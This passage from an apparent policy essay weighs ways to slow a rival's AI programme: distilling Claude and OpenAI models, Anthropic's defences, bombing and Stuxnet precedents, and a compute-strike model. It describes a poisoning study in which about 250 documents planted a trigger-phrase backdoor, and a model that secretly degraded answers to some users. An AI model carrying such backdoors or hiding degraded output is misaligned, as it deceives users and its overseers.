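| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
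| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |

The seventh laboratory, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company, apparently to collect such records.

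The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. Some of the increase probably reflects better detection, and the counts cover different periods. Not every exchange became training material, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that American agencies made similar accusations in an advisory of 8 September, and cautions that none of these disclosures measures how much China's AI sector depends on distillation.

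Still, these are large amounts of text. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per exchange, which put the February campaigns at 150 to 400 billion tokens. On the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. For comparison, Olmo 3, an American open model, used a set of 20 billion tokens of this kind.

Distillation also gets around the chip controls. A Chinese laboratory with money but too few chips can pay for answers that American chips compute. According to Interconnects, this is much easier than smuggling and installing tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic says Moonshot went further and secretly passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi. Anthropic concludes that chip controls still matter, because a laboratory needs many chips to distil on this scale.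 Buying answers saves a laboratory the chips it would need to generate them, but it still needs chips to train its own model.

OpenAI has disclosed a smaller campaign, which began in early July 2026 and targeted its models' hidden reasoning, according to its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests over two days in late July, and that OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI didn't say how many requests succeeded. It linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

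### What the countermeasures have achieved

Banning accounts one at a time did little because resellers ran thousands at once and replaced the ones they lost. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic's later measures seem to have worked much better. The company traces groups of accounts to the organisation behind them, asks suspicious users to prove their identity, and screens for requests meant to extract reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the screening wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

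These figures come from Anthropic alone, which can count only the extraction it detects. The reduction concerns hidden reasoning, so distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic expects a lasting contest with distillers and has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to beat the new defences.

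A distiller can also switch to other models. Zhipu wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, found that the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's best model. If a distiller takes equal amounts from three American companies and one of them blocks 95% of what it takes there, the distiller loses less than a third of its supply, or nothing if it can make up the difference from the other two. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which should make switching harder. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes this cooperation as a sign of American unease about China's open models.

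US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that distillers could face sanctions and trade blacklisting, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues for imposing these penalties in stages, from the blacklist to full financial sanctions, because technical defences alone don't penalise distillers. But Zhipu has been on the blacklist since January 2025, and that didn't stop it in June 2026. Harsher sanctions might work better, but they would also risk China cutting off critical minerals, as Just Security acknowledges.

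### What a rival loses when access ends

Nobody has measured the effect of distillation well. It is hard to see from outside because it depends on which skill is copied and how well a laboratory fits the material into its own training.

The loss would probably be moderate. Interconnects doubts that distillation is crucial to what the Chinese laboratories can do, or that its benefit can easily be expressed in months. The gains vary by skill. A laboratory with no training material for some skill can improve a great deal by copying it from another model, while in mathematics many models are now good enough to learn from. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. The model has to produce those attempts itself, which takes most of the computation.

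A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried by The Straits Times, similarly reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for chips. A White House memorandum of April 2026 took the same view, saying that distilled models look comparable only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example.

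Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, is probably the best available test of how much it hurts a developer to lose one model it wants to copy. Zhipu gave up on Fable and copied less well-guarded models instead. The US government's AI testing centre still judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far, though Zhipu might have done better with Fable.

ByteDance offers a hint of how much a developer is held back by having no teacher model to learn from. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade researchers to distil rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance remains one of China's leading AI companies, but it is also one of the richest, and the same choice might set a smaller laboratory back much further.

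Anthropic's research, however, found that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This makes distillation more valuable and a partial block less effective. If the new defences had cut Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 90%, about 15 million would have remained, nearly as many as the three laboratories in the February disclosure had collected together. A 99% cut would have left 1.5 million. Raising the share blocked from 90% to 99% may therefore matter more than reaching 90% in the first place.

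A laboratory that loses access to a model also loses its help with research. Alibaba used Claude to build its training systems and study new model designs, so losing all access would slow its engineers as well as its supply of training text. How much it would slow them depends on what they could use instead.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

A country that loses access to closed models can use the best open-weight one, so for most purposes it falls back by about three months. As with halved chip purchases, the delay is capped. It grows only if the gap between closed and open-weight models widens.

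Cutting off access to closed models could do more harm in some tasks. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed models in cybersecurity, and *Sovereign by necessity* reports the results. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages. The best closed models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. A country that wants AI to find holes in its own defences would still be much worse off without the closed models.

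The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a European country that adopts them to protect itself from Washington then depends on Beijing and on companies such as Moonshot for later versions.

The size of the gap may depend on distillation. If Chinese developers stay close partly by learning from American models, an effective ban would make the best open-weight models worse, and anyone who used them as a substitute would be further behind. It is too early to look for this effect, because Anthropic reported its new defences in October 2026, and developers of models released by December had probably collected much of their training material before then.

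### Old data and new data

A government can't take back the text and images a developer already has, but it can interrupt new supplies. These include new web pages, archives licensed from publishers, examples written by experts, and practice environments, which are simulated workplaces or programming tasks where a model learns by trial and error.

Website owners have been restricting AI companies' access to their sites on their own initiative. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year, site owners had put about 5% of a large public collection of web text off limits to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Among the most actively maintained sources, they had closed off more than a quarter. But many of these restrictions are only requests, which a company beyond the reach of the courts can ignore, so they could slow American developers, who risk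 being sued, more than Chinese ones. Publishers who license their archives face a similar problem, because they can refuse to sell new articles to a foreign laboratory but can't easily stop it from reading them.

Scale AI's customers show how fast developers can replace a data supplier. Scale hired people to write and grade training examples for several of the leading laboratories. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, and Meta's competitors worried that it would learn what they were working on. Within days Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year and was already talking to Scale's rivals. Handshake, one of those rivals, said demand had tripled overnight. Scale dismissed 14% of its staff in July, and Google released its next major model,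 Gemini 3, in November.

None of this shows exactly how long the replacement took, and nobody outside Google knows whether Gemini 3 would otherwise have arrived sooner. But the supplier seems to have suffered more than its customers. Google left by choice, and it had been spreading its orders among several companies for more than a year. A laboratory cut off from every foreign supplier at once by a government ban would have a harder time.

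In April 2026 *Wired* reported that Meta had stopped all work with Mercor after hackers broke into Mercor's systems. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write training material. Other laboratories were reviewing their contracts with Mercor. The worry was that the stolen files would reveal how the laboratories trained their models. Meta had other suppliers, including Scale.

These companies mainly sell the time of educated people, and a large country has plenty of them. The documents Reuters reviewed describe Chinese specialists preparing training material for Chinese models. Models can also do some of the work. Anthropic found Alibaba using Claude to help build practice environments, and Xiaomi using it to reconstruct them from records of programmers' sessions. A laboratory with access to a good model can therefore replace part of a lost data supply, which makes cutting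 off data alone even less effective.

### Spoiling a supply instead of cutting it

A supplier can also keep serving a customer but provide a worse product. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with limits that made it less effective at helping people build leading language models, without showing users when they applied. Willison (2026) quotes the disclosure in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. A day later, Willison reported that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and made the limits visible.

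Hidden degradation can harm a rival more than a refusal, because the rival may build on bad answers for weeks before it notices. But honest customers can't tell whether they are getting bad answers either, which is why Anthropic had to abandon hidden degradation so quickly. Visible degradation still has some effect. Fable passes suspicious requests to a weaker model, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might find it nearly impossible to use Fable to speed up their own work. Zhipu's retreat from Fable and its quick move to other models are consistent with this.

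An outsider can also corrupt the training data, and the developer may never find the corruption. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes training models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included a few corrupted documents. These documents made a model produce nonsense whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 of them were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

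The result suggests that an attacker does not need to corrupt a fixed percentage of the data, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Researchers had generally assumed the opposite, which would have made such attacks impractical as collections grew. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest model tested, and nobody has shown that the finding holds at that size. The planted behaviour was also very simple. The study did not establish whether so few documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as writing insecure code, or whether the behaviour would survive the further training that developers give a model before release.

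Even if the finding holds for the largest models, it is little evidence that planting flaws would delay a programme. A model with a planted flaw works normally until someone uses the trigger phrase, and the flaw neither reduces the developer's supply of chips nor delays its next model. Making a model worse in general is much harder, because 250 bad documents have little effect among billions of good ones, and a developer who noticed a large quantity of bad text would filter it out.

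A planted flaw could slow a programme if the developer discovered it and no longer trusted the model. In the worst case the developer would repeat the final training run, which might take a few months, while its researchers continued other work. Fear of hidden flaws could cause more delay than the flaws if it led a laboratory to check all its data by hand or give up foreign sources. The developer would be better prepared the next time, so the disruptor could not count on the same method working again.

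### How long the pressure lasts

Only cutting off access to new closed models puts anything like lasting pressure on a rival. The owners improve these models every few months, so a rival that wants to keep learning from the best ones needs access to each new release, which the owners can refuse. The delay is probably small, about three months for ordinary use and perhaps more in cybersecurity, and it depends on all the leading laboratories guarding their models about equally well. Losing a data supplier delays a well-funded developer once, by weeks or a few months. Web restrictions work slowly and mostly affect developers who obey them.

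Models that few people can buy are the best protected. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos, which it offers only to approved organisations. Restricting every leading model this way would put more pressure on China than any ban so far, but the American companies would lose most of their customers.

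## Two earlier campaigns: German ball bearings and Iranian centrifuges

The pressure on China's AI programme continues, so the delay it has caused can only be estimated. Two older campaigns are easier to judge. In 1943 American bombers tried to cripple German arms production by destroying ball-bearing factories, and investigators examined the manufacturers' records after the war. Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at an Iranian plant that international inspectors visited regularly.

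### The raids on Schweinfurt

Ball bearings let a shaft turn with little friction, and German aircraft makers alone used 2.4 million of them a month. About half of Germany's output came from plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). Correll (2010), in *The Cost of Schweinfurt*, puts the share at nearly two-thirds. Allied planners concluded that destroying a few factories could delay production of almost every German weapon.

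American bombers first attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943. In September the town's bearing factories produced 35% of what they had made before the raid. Germany therefore lost about a third of its bearing output if these factories normally supplied half of it, or a little over 40% if they supplied two-thirds. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that production had dropped by 38%, which falls between these estimates if he meant national production.

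A second raid on 14 October did more damage. Speer thought it had destroyed 67% of Schweinfurt's capacity. But German fighters and anti-aircraft guns brought down 60 of the 291 bombers that set out across the Channel, compared with 36 bombers lost in August. At that rate, a crew could expect to complete no more than five missions. The Americans stopped flying beyond the range of their escort fighters and did not attack Schweinfurt again until February 1944, when they had fighters that could escort the bombers all the way. The British, whose bomber chief dismissed such objectives as "panacea targets", did not bomb the town until then either.

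By the autumn of 1944, bearing production was back at its pre-raid level. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey checked the records of the bearing makers and their customers, questioned officials, and found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production. Speer agreed that a lack of bearings had not kept any tank or plane from being built.

### How Germany made up the shortfall

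After the August raid, Germany had enough bearings in stock to meet all its needs for six to eight weeks, or to replace a missing third of its supply for 18 to 24 weeks. It could therefore have lasted until somewhere between late December and early February without repairing any machines. Some factories were still so short of bearings that they sent men with knapsacks to collect each day's output. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, concludes that the planners had overlooked the size of these stocks and the number of bearings already on their way through the aircraft factories.

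Imports also helped. Sweden's direct exports covered only about a tenth of Germany's needs over a year, but if Germany had taken a year's deliveries in four months, they would have met 30% of its needs in that period. That would have covered nearly the whole shortfall if the bearings were the right types. To prevent this, American diplomats agreed in 1944 to press Sweden to spread its deliveries evenly over the year, according to a U.S. State Department telegram. They also wanted to stop the Swedish manufacturer, SKF, from changing orders that German customers had already placed.

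German engineers reduced the demand for ball bearings by redesigning equipment. Mançur Olson, an American economist, made this central to his explanation in 1962. According to a VoxEU column on his work, many German machines used ball bearings where plain bearings, which have no balls or rollers, would have worked. Once engineers had made the substitution, the remaining supply could equip many more machines. Olson criticised planners who assumed that each tank or aircraft needs a fixed quantity of every component, because that assumption makes the loss of any essential part look fatal to production.

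The plants were also less damaged than they looked from the air. Allied analysts studying photographs of the October raid estimated that it had destroyed more than half of Germany's bearing capacity. But *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports that the raid damaged only 10% of the machines, although some of them were in critical departments. Roofs and walls collapsed, but most of the machine tools underneath survived.

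The four months without raids gave Germany time to use all these remedies. An official with unlimited authority to requisition workers and materials began moving production to smaller sites. Speer had hesitated to do this in August because the factories would have stopped work during the move. By February 1944, Schweinfurt was only about 60% as valuable a target as it had been in October.

Speer believed that the Allies had given up a success they had already achieved, and Correll agrees that continued raids would have devastated German industry. The size of Germany's bearing stocks gives this some support. If Schweinfurt's output had stayed at a third of its old level, Germany would have begun to run out of bearings around the turn of the year, unless imports and redesign had closed the gap first. But the Americans could not have kept up such raids in 1943 while losing a fifth of their bombers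 each time. The plan failed largely because they could not repeat the raids as fast as Germany could adapt.

### Why the oil campaign worked

From May 1944 the Allies bombed the plants that made fuel from coal, and this time they kept returning. Thirteen of these plants made most of Germany's aviation fuel, and three newer ones made the small remainder. The plants' total output fell by about 95%, from more than 300,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September. Germany assigned up to 350,000 people to repairs and new construction, but the plants were too large and complex to disperse.

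The largest plant, Leuna, shows how much effort this took. Repair crews had it partly working again ten days after the first attack, and by early July, after a second, it was at 75% of capacity. It recovered to 53% after a raid on 7 July and to 35% after another on 20 July. Each recovery was weaker, partly because the crews had less time for repairs. They had 40 days before the 7 July raid, 13 before the 20 July raid and eight before the next one. In all, the Allies attacked Leuna 22 times and dropped over 18,000 tons of bombs on it, half as much again as they dropped on the bearing industry. Leuna still produced an average of 9% of its capacity until the end of the war.

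Germany had almost exhausted its oil stocks within six months of the first attacks. In early 1945 it massed 1,200 tanks in Poland to stop a Soviet advance, but they had no fuel and the Soviet army overran them. Olson accepted that substitution had reached its limit with oil. Germany was already using synthetic fuel in place of the crude oil it lacked, and after it lost Romania's oilfields in August 1944 it had few alternatives left.

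Tanks and planes burn fuel every day, so a fuel shortage stopped weapons that Germany already owned. A shortage of bearings would have mainly reduced the number of new weapons. Likewise, a country can't run the AI chips it already owns without electricity.

### When attacks speed up production

The Allies attacked German aircraft factories in the same months as the bearing plants. About 4,000 tons of bombs damaged or destroyed three-quarters of the buildings in the plants that made nearly all German aircraft. Fighter production still rose, from an average of 851 single-engine fighters a month in the second half of 1943 to 1,581 a month in the first half of 1944.

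The raids caused part of this increase. After the heaviest attacks, in February 1944, Germany moved aircraft production from the air force to a special staff under Speer's ministry. The staff found unused machines, replaced poor managers and cut the number of aircraft types. John Kenneth Galbraith, a director of the Survey, later called the attacks on bearings and aircraft plants "sadly useless" in Outlook India and credited the rise in output to more determined management and the relocation of machinery.

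But a good part of the increase would have happened anyway. Germany had planned in 1943 to build far more fighters, and the industry had spare capacity, as did the wider German economy, where many factories worked a single shift. An attack can push a government to correct this kind of waste only once, and only if the waste exists.

Aircraft manufacturers also became better at withstanding attack. A raid in August 1943 kept the Messerschmitt works at Regensburg below its planned output for five months. A much heavier raid in February 1944 kept it below plan for only four, because the company had by then spread its work among small factories hidden in the surrounding forests. Across the whole industry, the lighter raids of 1943 cost about three months of production and the heavier ones of February 1944 about two. Repeated attacks became less effective because the industry could use the time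 between them to reorganise, whereas at Leuna they became more effective because the plant could only repair what was already there.

But moving the machines to dispersed sites reduced output, and the scattered factories depended on railways, which the Allies later bombed. Germany also gained little from the extra fighters. Only a minority ever appeared in combat, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey could not establish what had happened to the rest. Shortages of fuel and pilots may have kept many on the ground. German generals recalled having only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the Normandy landings. An analyst who counted aircraft leaving the factories would have thought the German air force was growing stronger.

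Allied analysts made the opposite mistake, estimating that Germany was building 655 fighters a month in the first half of 1944, less than half the true number. Their photographs of damaged buildings were accurate but did not show that production had moved.

Bombing's effect on the Germans' will to resist is less clear. According to the VoxEU column, it stiffened their resistance. The Survey's interviews suggest that morale fell, and that most people wanted the war to end but kept working because they lived in a police state. Both accounts imply a similar effect on arms production.

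### What Stuxnet did to Iran's enrichment

Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 or earlier. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Later estimates went up to 2,000. Zetter (2011) explains that Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of its roughly 8,700 installed centrifuges each year, so about 800 replacements in a year would have been normal, but workers replaced at least that many in a few months.

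Outsiders know this because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had cameras outside the centrifuge halls. Inspectors could count the machines carried in and out but had no right to ask why. Albright and colleagues therefore called their assessment preliminary. Iran's centrifuges often broke and had been performing poorly for some time before the mass replacement.

The agency's quarterly reports show that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to 3,800 at the start of 2010, and did not get back near its old level until November 2010. But they also show that the plant's output of low-enriched uranium kept rising, evidently because the remaining machines were working better. Output rose from about 85 kilograms a month in the late summer and autumn of 2009 to 100 around the end of the year and 120 in the spring of 2010.

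The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that internal US government estimates put the setback from the whole sabotage effort at 18 months to two years. The number of working centrifuges took about a year and a half to recover, which is consistent with those estimates. But the estimates came from the government widely believed to have carried out the attack, and they depend on the assumption that Iran would otherwise have kept adding centrifuges.

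Jon Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, thinks Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily. The Cato Institute, which quotes him, adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. That growth rules out lasting damage but not a delay, because the stock might have grown faster without the worm. If the 1,100 idle centrifuges had worked as well as the others, output in early 2010 would have been more than a quarter higher. Losing that much output for a whole year would have put Iran about three months behind.

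Barzashka goes further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), calling the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and arguing that the worm may have helped Iran. It exposed weaknesses that Iran might not otherwise have noticed, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), and the number of centrifuges grew after the worm was discovered. Barzashka, quoted in Datamation, adds that Iran increased its weapons potential while the world thought its programme had been set back.

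Her last point is the most persuasive, because a government that overestimates a delay may do too little afterwards. The evidence that Stuxnet helped Iran is weaker. Enrichment was rising before the worm struck, so the later growth may have continued that trend. The most likely result seems to be a delay of a few months in output and a longer interruption to Iran's expansion, though nobody can confidently separate the worm's effect on expansion from that of Iran's own technical problems.

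A clearer example of an attack followed by acceleration came in April 2021, when an explosion cut the power at Natanz and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, up from 20% and much closer to the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. It may have wanted to do this anyway to gain leverage in talks with Washington, but the attack gave it the opportunity.

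### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow. American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme differed. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, put it at a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching again within months.

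These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Grossi was talking about restarting a few groups of machines and the CIA director about rebuilding an industry. Iran could restart some machines long before it rebuilt the industry. President Trump's claim that the strikes had obliterated the sites was about buildings, and the bearing raids showed that the state of a building may reveal little about production.

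How long Iran would need to make a bomb depends mostly on uranium it had already enriched. The agency estimates that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. That contains roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's benchmark for one bomb. Most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade was already done, so a small plant could do the rest. If this uranium survived, a year's delay in building centrifuges might delay a weapon by much less than a year.

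Nobody outside Iran could check whether the enriched stock had survived. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July 2025, and the inspectors left the country. Some later returned to sites that the bombs had not hit, but in November the agency said that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the stock. Inspectors had regularly weighed and sealed this material before the strikes, so the attack led to the loss of much of the evidence that would have shown how well it had worked.

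The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and struck more nuclear sites. Estimates of the additional delay are even less reliable, because inspectors had not verified Iran's uranium stock or its number of working centrifuges for eight months. The early return to war fits the shorter estimates for 2025 better than the longer ones, but it is poor evidence for them, because the two governments had other reasons to fight and may have feared nuclear activity they could no longer observe.

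### What carries over to AI chips

The lesson that applies most directly to an AI programme is that disruption has to be repeated. A single blow set Germany back for an autumn and Iran for a winter. But how hard it is to keep up the pressure depends on the instrument. The Americans lost a sixth to a fifth of the bombers they sent on each Schweinfurt raid, while Washington can keep a licensing rule in force for years with some lost sales and political friction. Export controls are more vulnerable to changes of policy. When the United States lifted its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip after three months, it gave China a respite much like the one it had given Germany between raids.

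Stocks of bearings protected Germany for months, much as a stockpile of imported memory protected Huawei for about two years. Memory is more like bearings than finished chips are, because a factory uses it up by building it into other products.

Substitution is easier with chips than it was with bearings. A bearing made for a tractor may not fit an aircraft engine, but the same chip can serve a shopping website or a weapons laboratory. Olson's argument that a partial cut falls on the least important uses first therefore applies especially well to compute. It applies less well to chipmaking tools, some of which have no substitute.

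German bearing production returned to its pre-raid level about a year after the first attack, and everyone reasonably called that a full recovery. But if a chip industry that had been growing 2.5-fold a year took a year to regain its old output, it would be making only 40% of what it would otherwise have made. If it then grew at its former rate, it would stay a year behind. An interruption from which a wartime bearing factory could fully recover can therefore do lasting harm to a fast-growing industry, unless that industry can catch up by expanding faster later.

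Outside pressure can also strengthen a government's commitment, as it seems to have done in Iran. Beijing's preference for Huawei's processors over imported H200s may be a milder case. This effect is hard to prove because Germany, Iran and China were all expanding their programmes before the pressure began. The German case suggests looking for changes that an attack plainly triggered, such as putting a new ministry in charge or moving factories into the woods, instead of attributing all later growth to the attack.

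No inspectors monitor AI programmes as they did Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors there could count broken centrifuges and weigh uranium, but experts still disagreed about whether Stuxnet had delayed Iran by two years or hardly at all, because nobody could observe how many centrifuges Iran would have added without it. With AI, outsiders have to estimate even how many chips a programme has lost. A government that wants to measure the effect of its pressure has a reason to prefer methods that leave outsiders some access, because a country being bombed is unlikely to let inspectors in.

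## Physical attacks on data centres and chip plants: a model and the Gulf strikes

As far as anyone has reported, no government has bombed a data centre or chip factory to slow another country's AI programme, but some strategists expect the threat of such attacks to restrain the race for superintelligence. Whether the threat could do so depends largely on how long an attack would delay the victim's programme, which a model published in 2026 estimates. In the same year, Iran damaged several Amazon data centres in the Gulf. It was not trying to delay AI, but its strikes are the best available evidence of how builders, customers and investors react to such attacks.

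### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, introduces Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory that fear of sabotage will deter states from building superintelligence. They think a state with the only superintelligence could develop weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence, and then dominate everyone else. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in just as much danger. Rivals therefore have good reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, first by covert sabotage and, if that fails, by physical attack.

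Under the theory, governments should also tell one another which projects would provoke sabotage, begin with mild measures, and let rivals check what they are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give one example of a project that should provoke a response: a huge fleet of AI systems that designs its own successors without human researchers.

In an essay for IAPS, Oscar Delaney gives his own rough odds for each step of the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. The theory works only if all three happen, and multiplying his estimates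 puts the chance of that at about 25%.

### How the strike model works

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI?* tests whether attacks on compute could cause a long enough delay. Its model treats superintelligence as a fixed amount of effective compute and calculates when each country would reach it without an attack. It uses Romeo Dean's forecast of growth in the world's compute and divides the total between countries using Epoch AI's data. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, because the model assumes that governments will have curbed imports, smuggling and rentals.

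The strike model forecasts software progress using a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, better algorithms depend partly on compute. Destroying chips therefore delays a country both by reducing its compute and by slowing its discovery of better algorithms. The strike model removes some compute from the forecast, recalculates software progress and works out how much later the country reaches the threshold.

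| What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% of existing compute, once | A small delay that soon fades |
| Chip production, which removes more than 90% of new compute for years | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, if the attack comes early |
| Both | Not much more delay at the peak, but later attacks still work |
| Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

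The small effect of destroying existing compute agrees with the simple delay formulas. Under those formulas, a country that loses 90% of its chips but keeps buying on schedule is only two months behind after two years.

Chip factories matter more than data centres because most of the compute that a fast-growing country will use doesn't exist yet. The advantage of attacking factories shrinks as the country approaches superintelligence, because by then it has installed most of the chips it needs and stopping production removes only the remainder. If the attacker also destroys the installed chips, the country depends on new ones again, so losing the factories still slows it down.

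Under continued destruction, few chips leave the factories and the attacker destroys 90% of those that do. Only about 1% of the planned new compute survives, which by the simple formula would eventually put the country's compute five years behind. In the model, research compute also has diminishing returns, so the last chips a country loses slow its progress more than the first.

Even so, in every scenario, an attack in the final year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years. For attacks in general, the essay gives a rough range of one to five years of delay.

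An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, many of them on the territory of a nuclear power, to cause a delay of years. According to the essay, this would be very difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have more sites to hit and less ability to strike far from home. The model takes the percentage destroyed as given and does not estimate the chance of success. Its delays therefore apply only to successful attacks, and the expected delay from attempting one is shorter.

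### Putting the surviving chips in one project

A government under attack could take over the surviving chips and give them to its best laboratory. The model assumes that the laboratory would get 90% of these chips and of any added later, and would stop serving customers to use all its compute for research. Before the attack, customers use 37% of the laboratory's compute.

If the laboratory had 15% of the country's compute before an attack and used 63% of that for research, its research compute was about 9.5% of the national total. If the attack destroys 90% of the country's chips, the laboratory's nine-tenths share of the remainder is 9% of the old total, so it has nearly as much research compute as before. If the attack destroys only half of the chips, the laboratory gets 45% of the old total, almost five times as much as before.

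In the model, concentrating compute this way nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on existing chips and chip production. After weaker attacks, the leading laboratory can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime, so an attacker could speed up the project it wanted to stop.

This remedy has limits that the simple arithmetic leaves out. A country can use it only once, and gains little if it was about to concentrate its chips anyway. The surviving chips would probably be scattered over many smaller sites, which suits experiments better than one enormous training run. Businesses that rely on AI would also lose nearly all their access just as the country was dealing with a military attack. A government might accept that loss if it thought superintelligence was a year away, but probably not if it thought it was ten years away.

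### Funding and software progress

The model assumes that the country under attack keeps paying for new data centres as it would have without the attacks. The essay concedes that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to put billions into buildings that might be bombed, but suggests that a government might pay instead if it considered AI important enough.

If a country loses 90% of its chips and fear then halves its purchases, it is 11 months behind two years later, compared with two months if its purchases don't fall. An attack that frightens investors can therefore set a country back more by deterring new data centres than by destroying existing ones.

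The result depends even more on software. Suppose that an attack one year before superintelligence destroys 90% of a country's compute and the country gets no new chips at all. Better software has to make up for the tenfold loss, and also for the 2.5-fold growth in chips that the final year would have brought. Together that is a factor of 25. If software improves A-fold a year, the delay in years is

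ln(25) / ln(A)

This comes to 35 months, close to the model's three-year maximum, if software improves threefold a year. It falls to 17 months if software improves tenfold a year and nine months if it improves 60-fold.

But researchers left with a tenth of their chips may not improve software as fast as before. If the attack slowed software progress from threefold to twofold a year, the delay would be more than five years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms improve in the long run only while experimental compute grows, so a country that could get no more chips might never reach the threshold.

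In the strike model, software progress can slow after an attack. The delays are shorter because the model also assumes that, close to superintelligence, AI systems do much of the research and progress becomes very fast. The three-year maximum therefore applies to a world with an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Without an explosion, attacks could cause longer delays, but governments would also have less reason to launch them.

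### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres

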